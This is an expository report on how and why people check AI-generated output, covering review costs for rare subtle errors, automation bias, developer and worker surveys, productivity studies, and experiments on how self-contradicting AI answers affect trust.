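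To understand the task, the reviewer has to know that a payment on day 30 is on time, which can't be learned from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives examples from other fields. A program might divide a yearly insurance premium by 365 when the industry convention is to use the actual number of days. Another might flag an aircraft for maintenance only when it has passed its limits for both flying hours and flights, although passing either one should be enough. Both programs run and look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the relevant rule.

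Next, the reviewer works out how the output does the task. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found that reviewers imagine the solution they expect and compare the actual code with it. This comparison works well when wrong code looks odd, but code with a subtle error usually looks much like the expected solution.

Reviewers also rely on the author. At least five of the ten stressed how much it helps to agree on an approach with the author beforehand, and reviewers can ask the author questions afterwards. A colleague who wrote "less than 30" may remember whether she thought about day 30. A model in a new session has no record of the choice, so any explanation it generates, however plausible, is weak evidence of why the line is there. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) put more weight on the expertise of the person who wrote the prompt when AI had written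 the code, but that person may be unable to explain every line.

Choosing what to check gets harder as the output gets longer. The expert reviewers read small changes, up to about 180 lines, from top to bottom. They split larger ones into pieces, or began with the easy parts or the core. One reviewed only part of a change because "it is impossible to fit [it] into my head". Another trusted the automated tests when a change was very big. Earlier research that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite found that reviewers were worse at detecting defects in the files that came last. Subtle errors are easier to miss than obvious ones because a reviewer has to look in the right place and ask the right question to find them.

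To check the chosen part, the reviewer needs a correct answer from a source other than the model. The printed table provides one for the tax question, and the March 31 test provides one for the billing function, though that test can't reveal the rounding fault in the regenerated version.

The last step of a review is to accept the output or ask for changes. Only five of the 25 reviews ended in approval, so a second look is normal. One reviewer, looking at the same change for the third time, skipped every file without open comments. Skipping those files is sensible when the author is human, because people seldom alter finished files for no reason, but a model that rewrites a whole file may alter anything in it, as the round trips in DELEGATE-52 showed.

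The reviewer of a regenerated file must compare the versions or reread the whole file. Software can list every line that differs, which helps a lot if only five lines have changed. If the model has also renamed variables and moved sections, the list may cover most of the file. At ten lines a minute, a 500-line file takes 50 minutes to read, and a reviewer who asks for two rounds of changes and rereads the file after each could spend two and a half hours on it.

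### What it costs to find one error

Suppose a review takes t minutes, a share p of outputs has a serious error, and the reviewer finds a share d of those errors. Each review then has a p × d chance of finding an error, so the average time spent per error found is

t / (p × d)

If a review takes 10 minutes, 2% of outputs have a serious error, and the reviewer finds 60% of those errors, then finding one error takes an average of 10 / (0.02 × 0.6) = 833 minutes, or about 14 hours. If a better model halves the error rate to 1%, that time doubles to about 28 hours. The table shows how this would look to the reviewer and to the people who use the output.

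| Outputs with a serious error | Share the reviewer finds | Hours per error found | Chance that 100 reviews find nothing | Errors missed in 10,000 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 60% | 14 | 30% | 80 |
| 1% | 60% | 28 | 55% | 40 |
| 1% | 30% | 56 | 74% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 278 | 94% | 4 |

The model with the 1% error rate makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 outputs, and without review all of them would get through. But a reviewer who checks 100 outputs spends nearly 17 hours and will more likely than not find nothing, so the reviews can easily seem like a waste of time.

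The third row shows what happens if the reviewer pays less attention because errors have become rare. The better model makes half as many errors, but the reviewer also catches only half as large a share of them, so 70 get through instead of 80, and most of the benefit of the better model is lost. If the firm also uses the model to produce twice as much, 140 errors get through, compared with 80 before.

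The formula leaves out the time people spend on false alarms and repairs, as well as what reviewers learn. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' discussions, proposes that shallow reviews create "comprehension debt", where developers understand less of their own code and so become worse at reviewing it. If that is right, shallow reviews now lower d in future reviews.

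### Attention when errors are rare

The fall in detection from 60% to 30% is an assumption, but research on attention gives good reason to expect some fall. People watching for a rare signal miss a larger share of its occurrences as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching. Psychologists call the decline over time the vigilance decrement, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes it as well documented.

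People who search images for a target also miss it more often when few images contain it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) illustrates this prevalence effect with the search for blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. When blast cells are rare, people lean towards answering "no". The paper warns that people who work under the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the value of a second opinion. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, both will miss only 16% if their mistakes are independent, but the full 40% if they miss the same ones.

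A third problem, automation bias, is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it independently. Researchers studied it in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it to how people divide their limited attention. On this account, a reviewer with other work to do gives less attention to a system that seems to need less watching.

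*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two results of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by filing the $2,789 figure. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as a lawyer might by reading only the contracts that an AI report lists as risky. The paper also cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

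### How many errors people find

In a recent experiment, people often followed a model's wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, they did much better than unaided people on the questions the model got right, but not measurably better on those it got wrong. On the latter, where the project most needed human judgement, they adopted the model's wrong answer more often than not.

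AI help can also steer attention towards minor problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs in which researchers had planted problems. Developers who started from a review by ChatGPT kept 89% of the issues it had listed. They reported more minor issues than developers who worked alone, but did not report a greater number of serious ones.

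Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not improve their checking. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people reviewed code with planted faults. Some sections carried the label of an invented AI tool, and other participants saw the same sections unlabelled. The label led reviewers to spend more time on the code but not to scrutinise it differently.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined naturally occurring errors in 50 AI-drafted medical notes that six emergency physicians had edited. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in. This 83% detection rate is based on a single error. The drafts also had six omissions, though these were probably minor, since the physicians often left out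 the same details when they wrote the notes themselves.

Review can work very well when errors are common. *For the record*, a survey of research on voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech-recognition errors are probably easier to spot than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The survey also reports that omissions are especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

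These results don't give a single detection rate, and the 60% in the cost calculation is only an illustration. People may also check more carefully in experiments than they do at work, because they usually know they are looking for errors and there are often many to find. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), for example, people judged answers that an AI system had extracted from science news, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. If the prevalence effect applies to this kind of reading, someone checking work with a 1% error rate will probably find a smaller share of the errors.

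### How much time review takes

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, measured how AI affected the working time of 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

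Checking accounted for part of the extra time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% of them said they read every line of generated code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time. That is about 11 minutes of a task that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without it. With AI, the developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, but they spent less time writing code and looking things up, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from review.

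The gap between belief and measurement matters at least as much for review as the slowdown itself. If people can misjudge the effect on their total time by nearly 40 percentage points, their impressions of how long they spend checking are weak evidence too.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

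In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. METR doubts the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

Faster writing leaves more for reviewers to do. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, developers were proposing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The company coped partly by doing more human reviews but mostly by having AI review the code, so people looked at a smaller share of the changes:

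| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This is consistent with people having a fixed amount of time for careful review. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

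Developers at the company didn't undo changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. As He and colleagues point out, this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed and costs that appear later. However, *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites figures from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than individual output. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place.

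Reviewing generated text also takes time for doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which drafts from GPT-4 increased the time doctors spent reading and didn't reduce the time they spent replying. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, which gave staff more text to read. These studies used early models, but Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers 146,000 conversations, also reports that mistakes in drafts can take up doctors' time.

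### When checking is quick

For many tasks, checking the work is far quicker than doing it. If a model finds a termination clause in a 200-page contract and gives the page number, a lawyer can confirm it in a minute. A timetable may take hours to build by hand, but software can check it for clashes almost instantly.

Code is much easier to review when it fails a test. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course. Whenever the AI wrote a correct program, the course software tried to replace it with one that had a small fault, and students could see which test it failed. Students were more likely to repair the code directly after one of these faults than after a failure that came from their own prompt, and their next attempt was also more likely to succeed. The failing test showed them that there was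 an error and gave them an example of it. When code with a subtle error passes its tests, the reviewer has no such warning or example.

Checking is slow when the reviewer has to confirm that the model missed nothing. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes public defenders who might use AI to search video evidence. A lawyer can watch any moment the AI flags, but if it finds nothing useful, the lawyer can be sure only by watching hours of video, often from several cameras, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. The lawyer with the contract has the same problem if the model finds no termination clause.

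Experience also helps. One expert in the study by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues gave feedback without stopping to think because she reviewed every change to the project and knew the code well. If an expert with good tests needs 3 minutes per review and finds 90% of the errors, then at a 2% error rate, finding each error takes less than 3 hours on average, compared with 14 hours in the first example.

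Reviewers can also save time by concentrating on risky outputs. Suppose 80% of the serious errors are in a fifth of the outputs, and the reviewer can tell which fifth. The error rate there is 8%, so at 10 minutes per review and 60% detection, finding each error takes about 3.5 hours. This works better when risky outputs are easier to identify. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from the first system but 29.6% from the second, probably because the second system's doubtful cases were easier to identify.

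### When skipping review is rational

Skipping review makes sense when the errors it would catch cost less than the time it takes. If L is the average loss from a serious error that gets through and w is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, review pays for itself when

p × d × L > t × w

At $60 an hour, the about 14 hours of review in the first example cost $833, so review is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than that on average. With the model that makes half as many errors, the threshold rises to $1,667. A firm could reasonably stop checking summaries of internal meetings but keep checking payments to suppliers. *AI Mismatches* (2025) makes a similar point about creative tools, whose errors may need no special safeguards because they are often mild and easy to see.

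L should count only the extra loss from finding an error late. If a colleague will use the figures tomorrow and is sure to notice a mistake, that loss may be a few minutes' work. Subtle errors are less likely to be noticed this way, so they can do damage for longer. An error in the billing function, for example, could overcharge customers for months.

Rare, very expensive errors make L, the average cost of a serious error, hard to estimate from experience. If 999 of every 1,000 serious errors cost $100 each and one costs $5 million, the average is about $5,100, and review is worthwhile even with the better model. But a reviewer could catch hundreds of errors without finding one expensive enough to justify the time spent on review.

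The person who decides whether to review carefully may also not be the one harmed by mistakes. The company that He and colleagues studied measured its success by the number of code changes that developers completed. Approving a change after a quick look raised that number, while an error the reviewer missed could harm a customer.

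## What workers say about why they review

Workers most often say they check AI output because of what could go wrong if it contained a mistake. They also mention errors they have seen before, the quality of their work and company rules. In the two most detailed surveys, people gave their reasons in their own words, and neither survey lists getting different answers to the same question as a common reason.

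### What prompts checking and what stops it

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who used generative AI on the job at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, if possible one where the AI created something, one where it supplied information and one where it gave advice. Removing vague and duplicate examples left 936 examples. The workers believed they had thought critically in 555 of them, or 59%.

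Most of the critical thinking the workers described was checking the AI's output, though the term can also cover setting a goal or rewriting a prompt. In their written answers, 125 people mentioned testing the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran without errors, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources. A nurse, for example, checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 mentioned looking up the sources the AI had cited.

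The table shows how many of the 319 people mentioned each reason for thinking critically and each obstacle to it. One person could mention several.

| Reason or obstacle | People | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Reasons** | | |
| Avoiding harm | 116 | A pharmacist feared suspension if her training record contained an error |
| Improving the work | 74 | A man rewrote clichéd website text before showing it to his bosses |
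| Learning | 13 | A programmer wanted to manage without AI next time |
| **Obstacles** | | |
| Trust in the AI or reliance on it | 83 | A user "knew ChatGPT could do it" |
| Not knowing how to improve the answer | 72 | A user couldn't see how to fix a text that colleagues had criticised |
| Not being able to judge the answer | 58 | A user couldn't check translations or mathematics |
| An unimportant task | 55 | Social media posts |
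| Lack of time | 44 | A salesperson had to meet a daily quota |
| AI output used only as an aid | 14 | An image served as a visual reference |
| Checking is someone else's job | 11 | A marketing writer left it to another part of the team |

Workers wanted to avoid harms such as wrong results from code, outdated information and faulty formulas. Any of these could be subtle, but the workers described the consequences of the errors, not how easy the errors were to see. One programmer complained of repetition rather than inconsistency, because the AI kept recommending the same wrong fix even when he asked for a different one.

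Many of the obstacles would remain even if people cared more about checking. Telling someone to read a translation carefully helps little if they can't judge it. The 72 people who didn't know how to improve an answer had a different problem, since many of them already knew that something was wrong with it.

Lee and colleagues also warn against checking only important work. They cite earlier research on automation, which found that people who rarely practise a skill lose it and are then unprepared when they need it. This is an argument against skipping review whenever a mistake would do little harm, because routine checks may keep a reviewer in practice for catching serious mistakes. But the survey didn't measure anyone's skill, so it can't show how much practice is enough.

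### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

For each task, the workers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. Lee and colleagues then used logistic regression, a statistical model of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how each rating related to whether workers said they had thought critically.

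Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking (coefficient −0.69; exp(−0.69) ≈ 0.5). The odds were about 1.3 times as high for each additional point of confidence in doing the task (coefficient 0.26) and about 1.4 times as high for each additional point of confidence in evaluating the output (coefficient 0.31).

Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task. If their confidence in the AI were one point higher and everything else stayed the same, the chance would be about 43%. If their confidence in their own ability were one point higher instead, it would be about 66%. The evidence for the negative relation with confidence in the AI is much stronger than for the two positive relations, which were only just statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

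This pattern is worrying because the people who feel least able to evaluate an answer are also less likely to report examining it. But the survey can't show that confidence makes people careless. Some tasks are easy for AI, and people could reasonably be more confident in those outputs and check them less. To distinguish carelessness from reasonable confidence, the researchers would have needed to know which outputs were wrong.

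General trust in AI had no measurable relation to critical thinking once the analysis accounted for confidence in the AI for the particular task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task had already captured the effect of general trust. A developer may trust AI to rename variables but distrust it with payment code, so a measure of general trust alone can be a poor guide to what that person checks.

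The workers also compared the effort of six kinds of thinking with and without AI. They were least likely to report that AI saved effort on evaluation, which includes checking quality. They reported less effort for evaluation in 55% of examples, compared with 69% to 79% for the other five kinds, which include recalling facts and putting ideas together. They reported more effort for evaluation in 16% of examples, compared with 4% to 5% for the other five.

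### Reports of checking and records of it

These answers describe what people remember and are willing to report. Lee and colleagues did not observe the workers checking anything or measure how many errors they found. They began by showing participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code, to help them recognise it in their own work, which may have encouraged them to report more of it. Participants were paid volunteers from an online research platform, and 72% were under 35. Six of the study's seven authors worked at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants for office work, although the finding that confidence in AI goes with less critical thinking does not promote those products.

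Even the finished work wouldn't show how carefully someone had checked it. A person who uses an AI draft unchanged may have read every line and decided it was good enough, or may not have read it at all.

Surveys can also seem to disagree when they ask different questions. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a global study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, 66% of workers who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking it. Other surveys find that most users do check. Both can be true, because someone who checks only half of the output could truthfully report both behaviors. KPMG also advises companies on how to manage AI, so it has an interest in showing that employees use AI carelessly.

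Workplace records don't depend on workers' memories, though they have their own limits. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineers' work.

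These results support developers' statements that AI output takes time to review. The reason is unclear, because reviewers might ask for more revisions if the code had more errors, the changes were larger or the reviewers had become stricter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, a smaller share of changes received a written comment after AI use grew. The two findings may be compatible, since a firm can review fewer of its changes and still comment more on those it reviews.

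### When people check only what looks suspicious

The general public gives many of the same reasons as knowledge workers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. The sample matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. An open question asked whether, why and how they checked AI results. Of the 890 people who gave a relevant reply, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked.

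Some people who checked had been given references that didn't exist or had found mistakes in answers to simple questions. Others said they were responsible for the result, didn't want to send a client something wrong or feared looking stupid. Company rules required at least one to check every response. People who didn't check often said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI or that checking would use up the time they were trying to save. One trusted it because it had "access to the entire internet".

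The 75% may be too high. Just before asking about checking, Kelley and colleagues asked people how often AI makes mistakes and how often it makes each of five kinds, which could have made checking seem like the right answer. Replies such as "yes" also don't show whether someone checks every answer or one in twenty.

In about 11% of the replies, people said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. The true share who do this is probably higher, because people chose what to mention. Kelley and colleagues warn that suspicion may be a poor trigger for checking, because users may skip the check when an output's only errors are hard to detect. Most people, for example, would see no reason to check the $2,789 tax answer against the official table.

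Suppose ten of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and five of those ten look odd. A user who checks only odd-looking answers can find five errors and will miss the other five. Now suppose a better model makes only five errors in 100 answers, one that looks odd and four that look normal. The user can now find only one error and will miss four, just one fewer than before. All the errors this user has found looked odd, so they may conclude that AI errors usually do.

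Some survey respondents checked the AI's output at first but stopped as they came to trust it. This is reasonable only if their early checks were good enough to reveal subtle errors.

One person said they might not check an answer if they knew the subject well enough to judge it. By checking, they meant searching for information elsewhere. Lee and colleagues found that confidence in one's own ability goes with more critical thinking, but they also counted using one's own knowledge to judge an answer as critical thinking, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with this comment.

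### How people react to warnings about inconsistency

Kelley and colleagues also showed people several short texts about AI, of the kind a company might put on its website or beside an AI answer. People could highlight words as liked or helpful, or as disliked or unhelpful. They responded less favourably to text about AI getting things wrong, and particularly unfavourably to text about AI giving inconsistent results, such as a statement that a product's answers "might be changing daily".

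This is the most direct sign in these surveys that inconsistency bothers people, but it is ambiguous. A person might highlight those words because they disliked the idea of answers that change, thought the warning was useless or found it badly written. "Changing daily" also suggests a company updating its product rather than a tool giving two answers to the same question in one afternoon. And disliking a statement about inconsistency doesn't show that inconsistency is why a person checks answers.

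People preferred advice about what to do. In one message meant to appear beside an answer, "Verify the results" received about four positive marks for every negative one, compared with about 1.5 for the words about AI making mistakes. Some people asked for more detail, including how to check quickly and how often AI is wrong.

Kelley and colleagues therefore recommend that companies avoid vague, repeated warnings, explain how to check answers, and describe how their models are improving. Three of the five authors work at Google, which sells AI tools and would benefit from showing users fewer warnings and more signs of progress. The other two work at the Ad Council Research Institute. The advice to explain how to check answers is sensible regardless of Google's interest. But if companies chose their wording only by what people liked, users would hear less about inconsistency even where it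 mattered to them.

### Answers that are "almost right"

Developers have described the errors themselves more directly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses to its 2025 annual survey. When the survey asked which problems developers had met with AI tools, 66% chose answers that were "almost right, but not quite" and 45.2% chose the extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

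Stack Overflow's own summary, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), swaps these figures, giving 45% for answers that are almost right and 66% for extra time spent fixing them. This is probably a mistake, because The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* also gives 66% for "almost right", and Stack Overflow's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), gives 45% for debugging.

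"Almost right" is the closest wording in these surveys to a description of subtle errors, but it also covers errors that are easy to notice. It could describe a billing function that overcharges customers who pay on day 30 or a script that stops because of one misspelled name. The 66% figure therefore doesn't measure how many developers had trouble seeing the errors.

The 2025 survey also asked why developers might still want help from another person if AI could do most coding tasks. About 75% cited a lack of trust in the AI's answers, 62% cited ethical or security concerns, and 61% cited wanting to understand their code fully. The last reason would apply even to code with no errors, because a developer who has to maintain a program for years needs to know how it works.

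### Why trust did not rise from 31% to 87%

In 2025, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% had some level of trust in AI output, which it called a huge increase from 31%. The two figures come from questions with different answer options.

In 2025, developers rated their trust in AI on a scale from high trust to high distrust, with a neutral option. In 2026, they chose the statement that best described when they trusted AI. The table shows how the 14,304 respondents answered.

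| Answer in 2026 | Share | Included in the 87% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% | Yes |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% | Yes |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% | Yes |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% | No |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% | Yes |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI | 0.5% | No |

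A developer who thinks AI code is often wrong, and uses it only when a test can quickly show whether it works, would probably have chosen distrust in 2025. With the same views in 2026, that developer would choose the first answer in the table and count towards the 87%.

The most popular answer, chosen by 48%, was accepting AI output only when it is easy to verify. This hardly describes trust, because these people are relying on the check. Stack Overflow describes them as trusting AI only for tasks that are low-risk and easy to verify, but risk was part of a separate answer, which 16.3% chose.

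A question that changed less gives a better idea of the trend. In 2025, 59.7% of developers viewed AI tools favourably and 20.4% unfavourably. In 2026, the figures were 62.0% and 21.5%. Developers may have learned to use AI better over that year, but these answers don't suggest that confidence nearly tripled.

The 31% is itself uncertain, because different accounts give different figures for trust in 2025:

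- The 33% comes from the survey's own section on AI and combines high trust with some trust.
- Stack Overflow also gave 29%, down from 40% in earlier years, without a breakdown. This might be the share with some trust but not high trust, since 33% minus 3% is about 30%.
- In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, an interview, Stack Overflow's chief executive said about 30%. That could be a rounded version of any of the others.
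- The 2026 results give 31%, also without a breakdown. In the 2025 press release, 31% was the share of developers who had distrusted AI in 2024, so somebody may have copied the wrong number.

The best figure for 2025 is therefore 33%, because it comes with the matching figure for distrust and a share for high trust.

The fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 has a similar problem, because the survey's answer options changed. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) explains that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which redistributed the answers. Some people who would have reported a little trust in 2024 could now choose neither trust nor distrust. But the neutral option should also have drawn people away from distrust, and distrust still rose from 31% to 46%, so the rise in distrust is more convincing than the fall in trust.

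Differences between tools can't fully explain why some developers trust AI output more than others. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted it, compared with 22% in Germany, though the most popular tools are available in both countries. Developers' experience, the kind of work they do and how they use a rating scale may all affect their answers.

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of respondents said they use AI to write code in areas they know well, and only 20% said they use it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers already depend on. This fits the popularity of the answer about easy verification, because an experienced developer can check familiar code faster and a mistake in a live system does immediate harm.

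In the same survey, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources. Stack Overflow presents citations as the way users verify answers, but people can value a citation without opening it. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells access to its archive for use in AI systems and a product that supplies companies' AI with verified knowledge. Evidence that developers distrust AI, or trust it only with good sources, gives customers a reason to buy both.

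### Time spent correcting AI output

Atlassian, which makes software for organising work, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries for its *Developer experience report 2025* (2025), and 68% of the developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, Atlassian found that 26% reported saving ten hours or more, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI.

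Engineering leaders also reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. Developers may be accepting work too quickly and leaving their managers to find the problems, or leaders may now be supervising more AI work themselves. The survey result alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it combines correcting errors with other kinds of management.

The fall from 68% to 26% is a weak basis for measuring how much time review takes, because it may have causes other than checking. Developers who have used AI every day for two years may no longer remember how long a task took without it, and their first estimates may have been too high, like those of the developers in METR's experiment.

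Atlassian's interpretation also suits its business. In *Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes*, Harris (2026) interprets the survey as evidence that companies need to fix friction in the rest of developers' work, and Atlassian sells tools for planning and coordinating that work. The interpretation may still be right, since the firms Chen and Stratton studied also gained less in finished software than in coding speed, and review was a bottleneck there.

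### Polished work that someone else has to check

Some people don't check AI text because a colleague will. The marketing writer in the study by Lee and colleagues relied on another part of the team to verify and rewrite it. This can work well if the colleague has time to check the text and knows that nobody else has, but the text goes unchecked if the colleague assumes the writer has already done it.

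AI can also make this second check less effective, because it improves a document's wording without necessarily improving its contents. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (Sands, 2026) describes a test by Atlassian's own research group in which reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished. For example, if reviewers caught half the flaws in a rough draft, they would catch about 39% in the polished one.

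Before AI, clumsy writing often meant that the author had rushed or hadn't understood the subject, so a manager could use it to decide which reports to read closely. It was never a perfect sign, since good writers make mistakes too, but a model can now fix clumsy writing in seconds. Checking a report only when something seems wrong is therefore even less reliable. A colleague who receives the report sees only the finished text, and knows less than the author about which parts came from AI and which figures someone has confirmed.

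This result comes from what reviewers did, unlike most of the survey evidence. But Atlassian sells an AI assistant and presents the finding alongside its own quick remedy, so a test by researchers with no product to promote would be more convincing.

### How much inconsistency and subtle errors matter to workers

The surveys give good evidence that people check because AI makes mistakes and because they would suffer the consequences. They also give some evidence that nearly correct answers are a particular problem, mainly from the 66% of developers who chose "almost right". The study by Kelley and colleagues includes company rules among the reasons but gives no count, so these results don't show how many people check only because their employer requires it.

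There is much less evidence about inconsistency, partly because of what researchers asked. Kelley and colleagues listed five kinds of mistake: wrong facts, invented things, claims that experts would dispute, language errors and ignored instructions. People who had received two different answers to the same question couldn't report it there. They could have mentioned it in the open question about checking, and the knowledge workers had a similar chance in their study, but it doesn't appear among the reasons in either study.

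Inconsistency may still have an effect. Most users ask a question once, so they never see the other answers they might have received. Someone who gets a good summary on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday will probably remember the mistake and would tell a researcher that they check because AI makes mistakes, even though the difference between the two days may be what made them start checking.

The reasons also overlap. An accountant who checks a figure because she is responsible for it would have little need to check if the figure were always right. She might also spend most of her time looking for subtle errors, yet give "I'm responsible for the result" as her only reason. To separate these motives, researchers would have to ask what would let people stop checking. For example, they could ask whether the accountant would still review the output if the tool gave the same answer every time, if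 it made the same number of errors but marked each one, or if somebody else were liable for the mistakes.

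## How inconsistency and errors affect trust

Surveys record the reasons people give for checking AI output, but experiments can more easily separate the effect of inconsistency from the effect of errors, because researchers choose what each person sees. In most of these experiments, people rely less on an AI after they see it contradict itself or make a mistake. This doesn't always improve their decisions, because they may reject right answers along with wrong ones. They also tend to keep following an AI when they haven't noticed its errors.

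### How the experiments work

Researchers usually give everyone the same kind of task, such as a question with two possible answers, but vary the AI output. Some people might read a consistent answer and others an answer that contradicts itself. Researchers then measure trust with a questionnaire, reliance by how often people's final answers match the AI's, and accuracy by how often those final answers are right.

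A fall in reliance is useful only if people are rejecting wrong answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, therefore separately measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

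### Answers that contradict themselves

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The AI wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

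People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Each question had only two possible answers, so everyone who disagreed with a wrong answer was right, and accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.3%. The contradictions helped, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers when the contradiction was visible on the screen.

The benefit depended on where the contradictions were. They arose naturally when ChatGPT wrote the explanations, appearing in 3 of the 12 for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. Because every contradiction came with a wrong answer, the experiment couldn't show whether contradictions would also put people off right answers.

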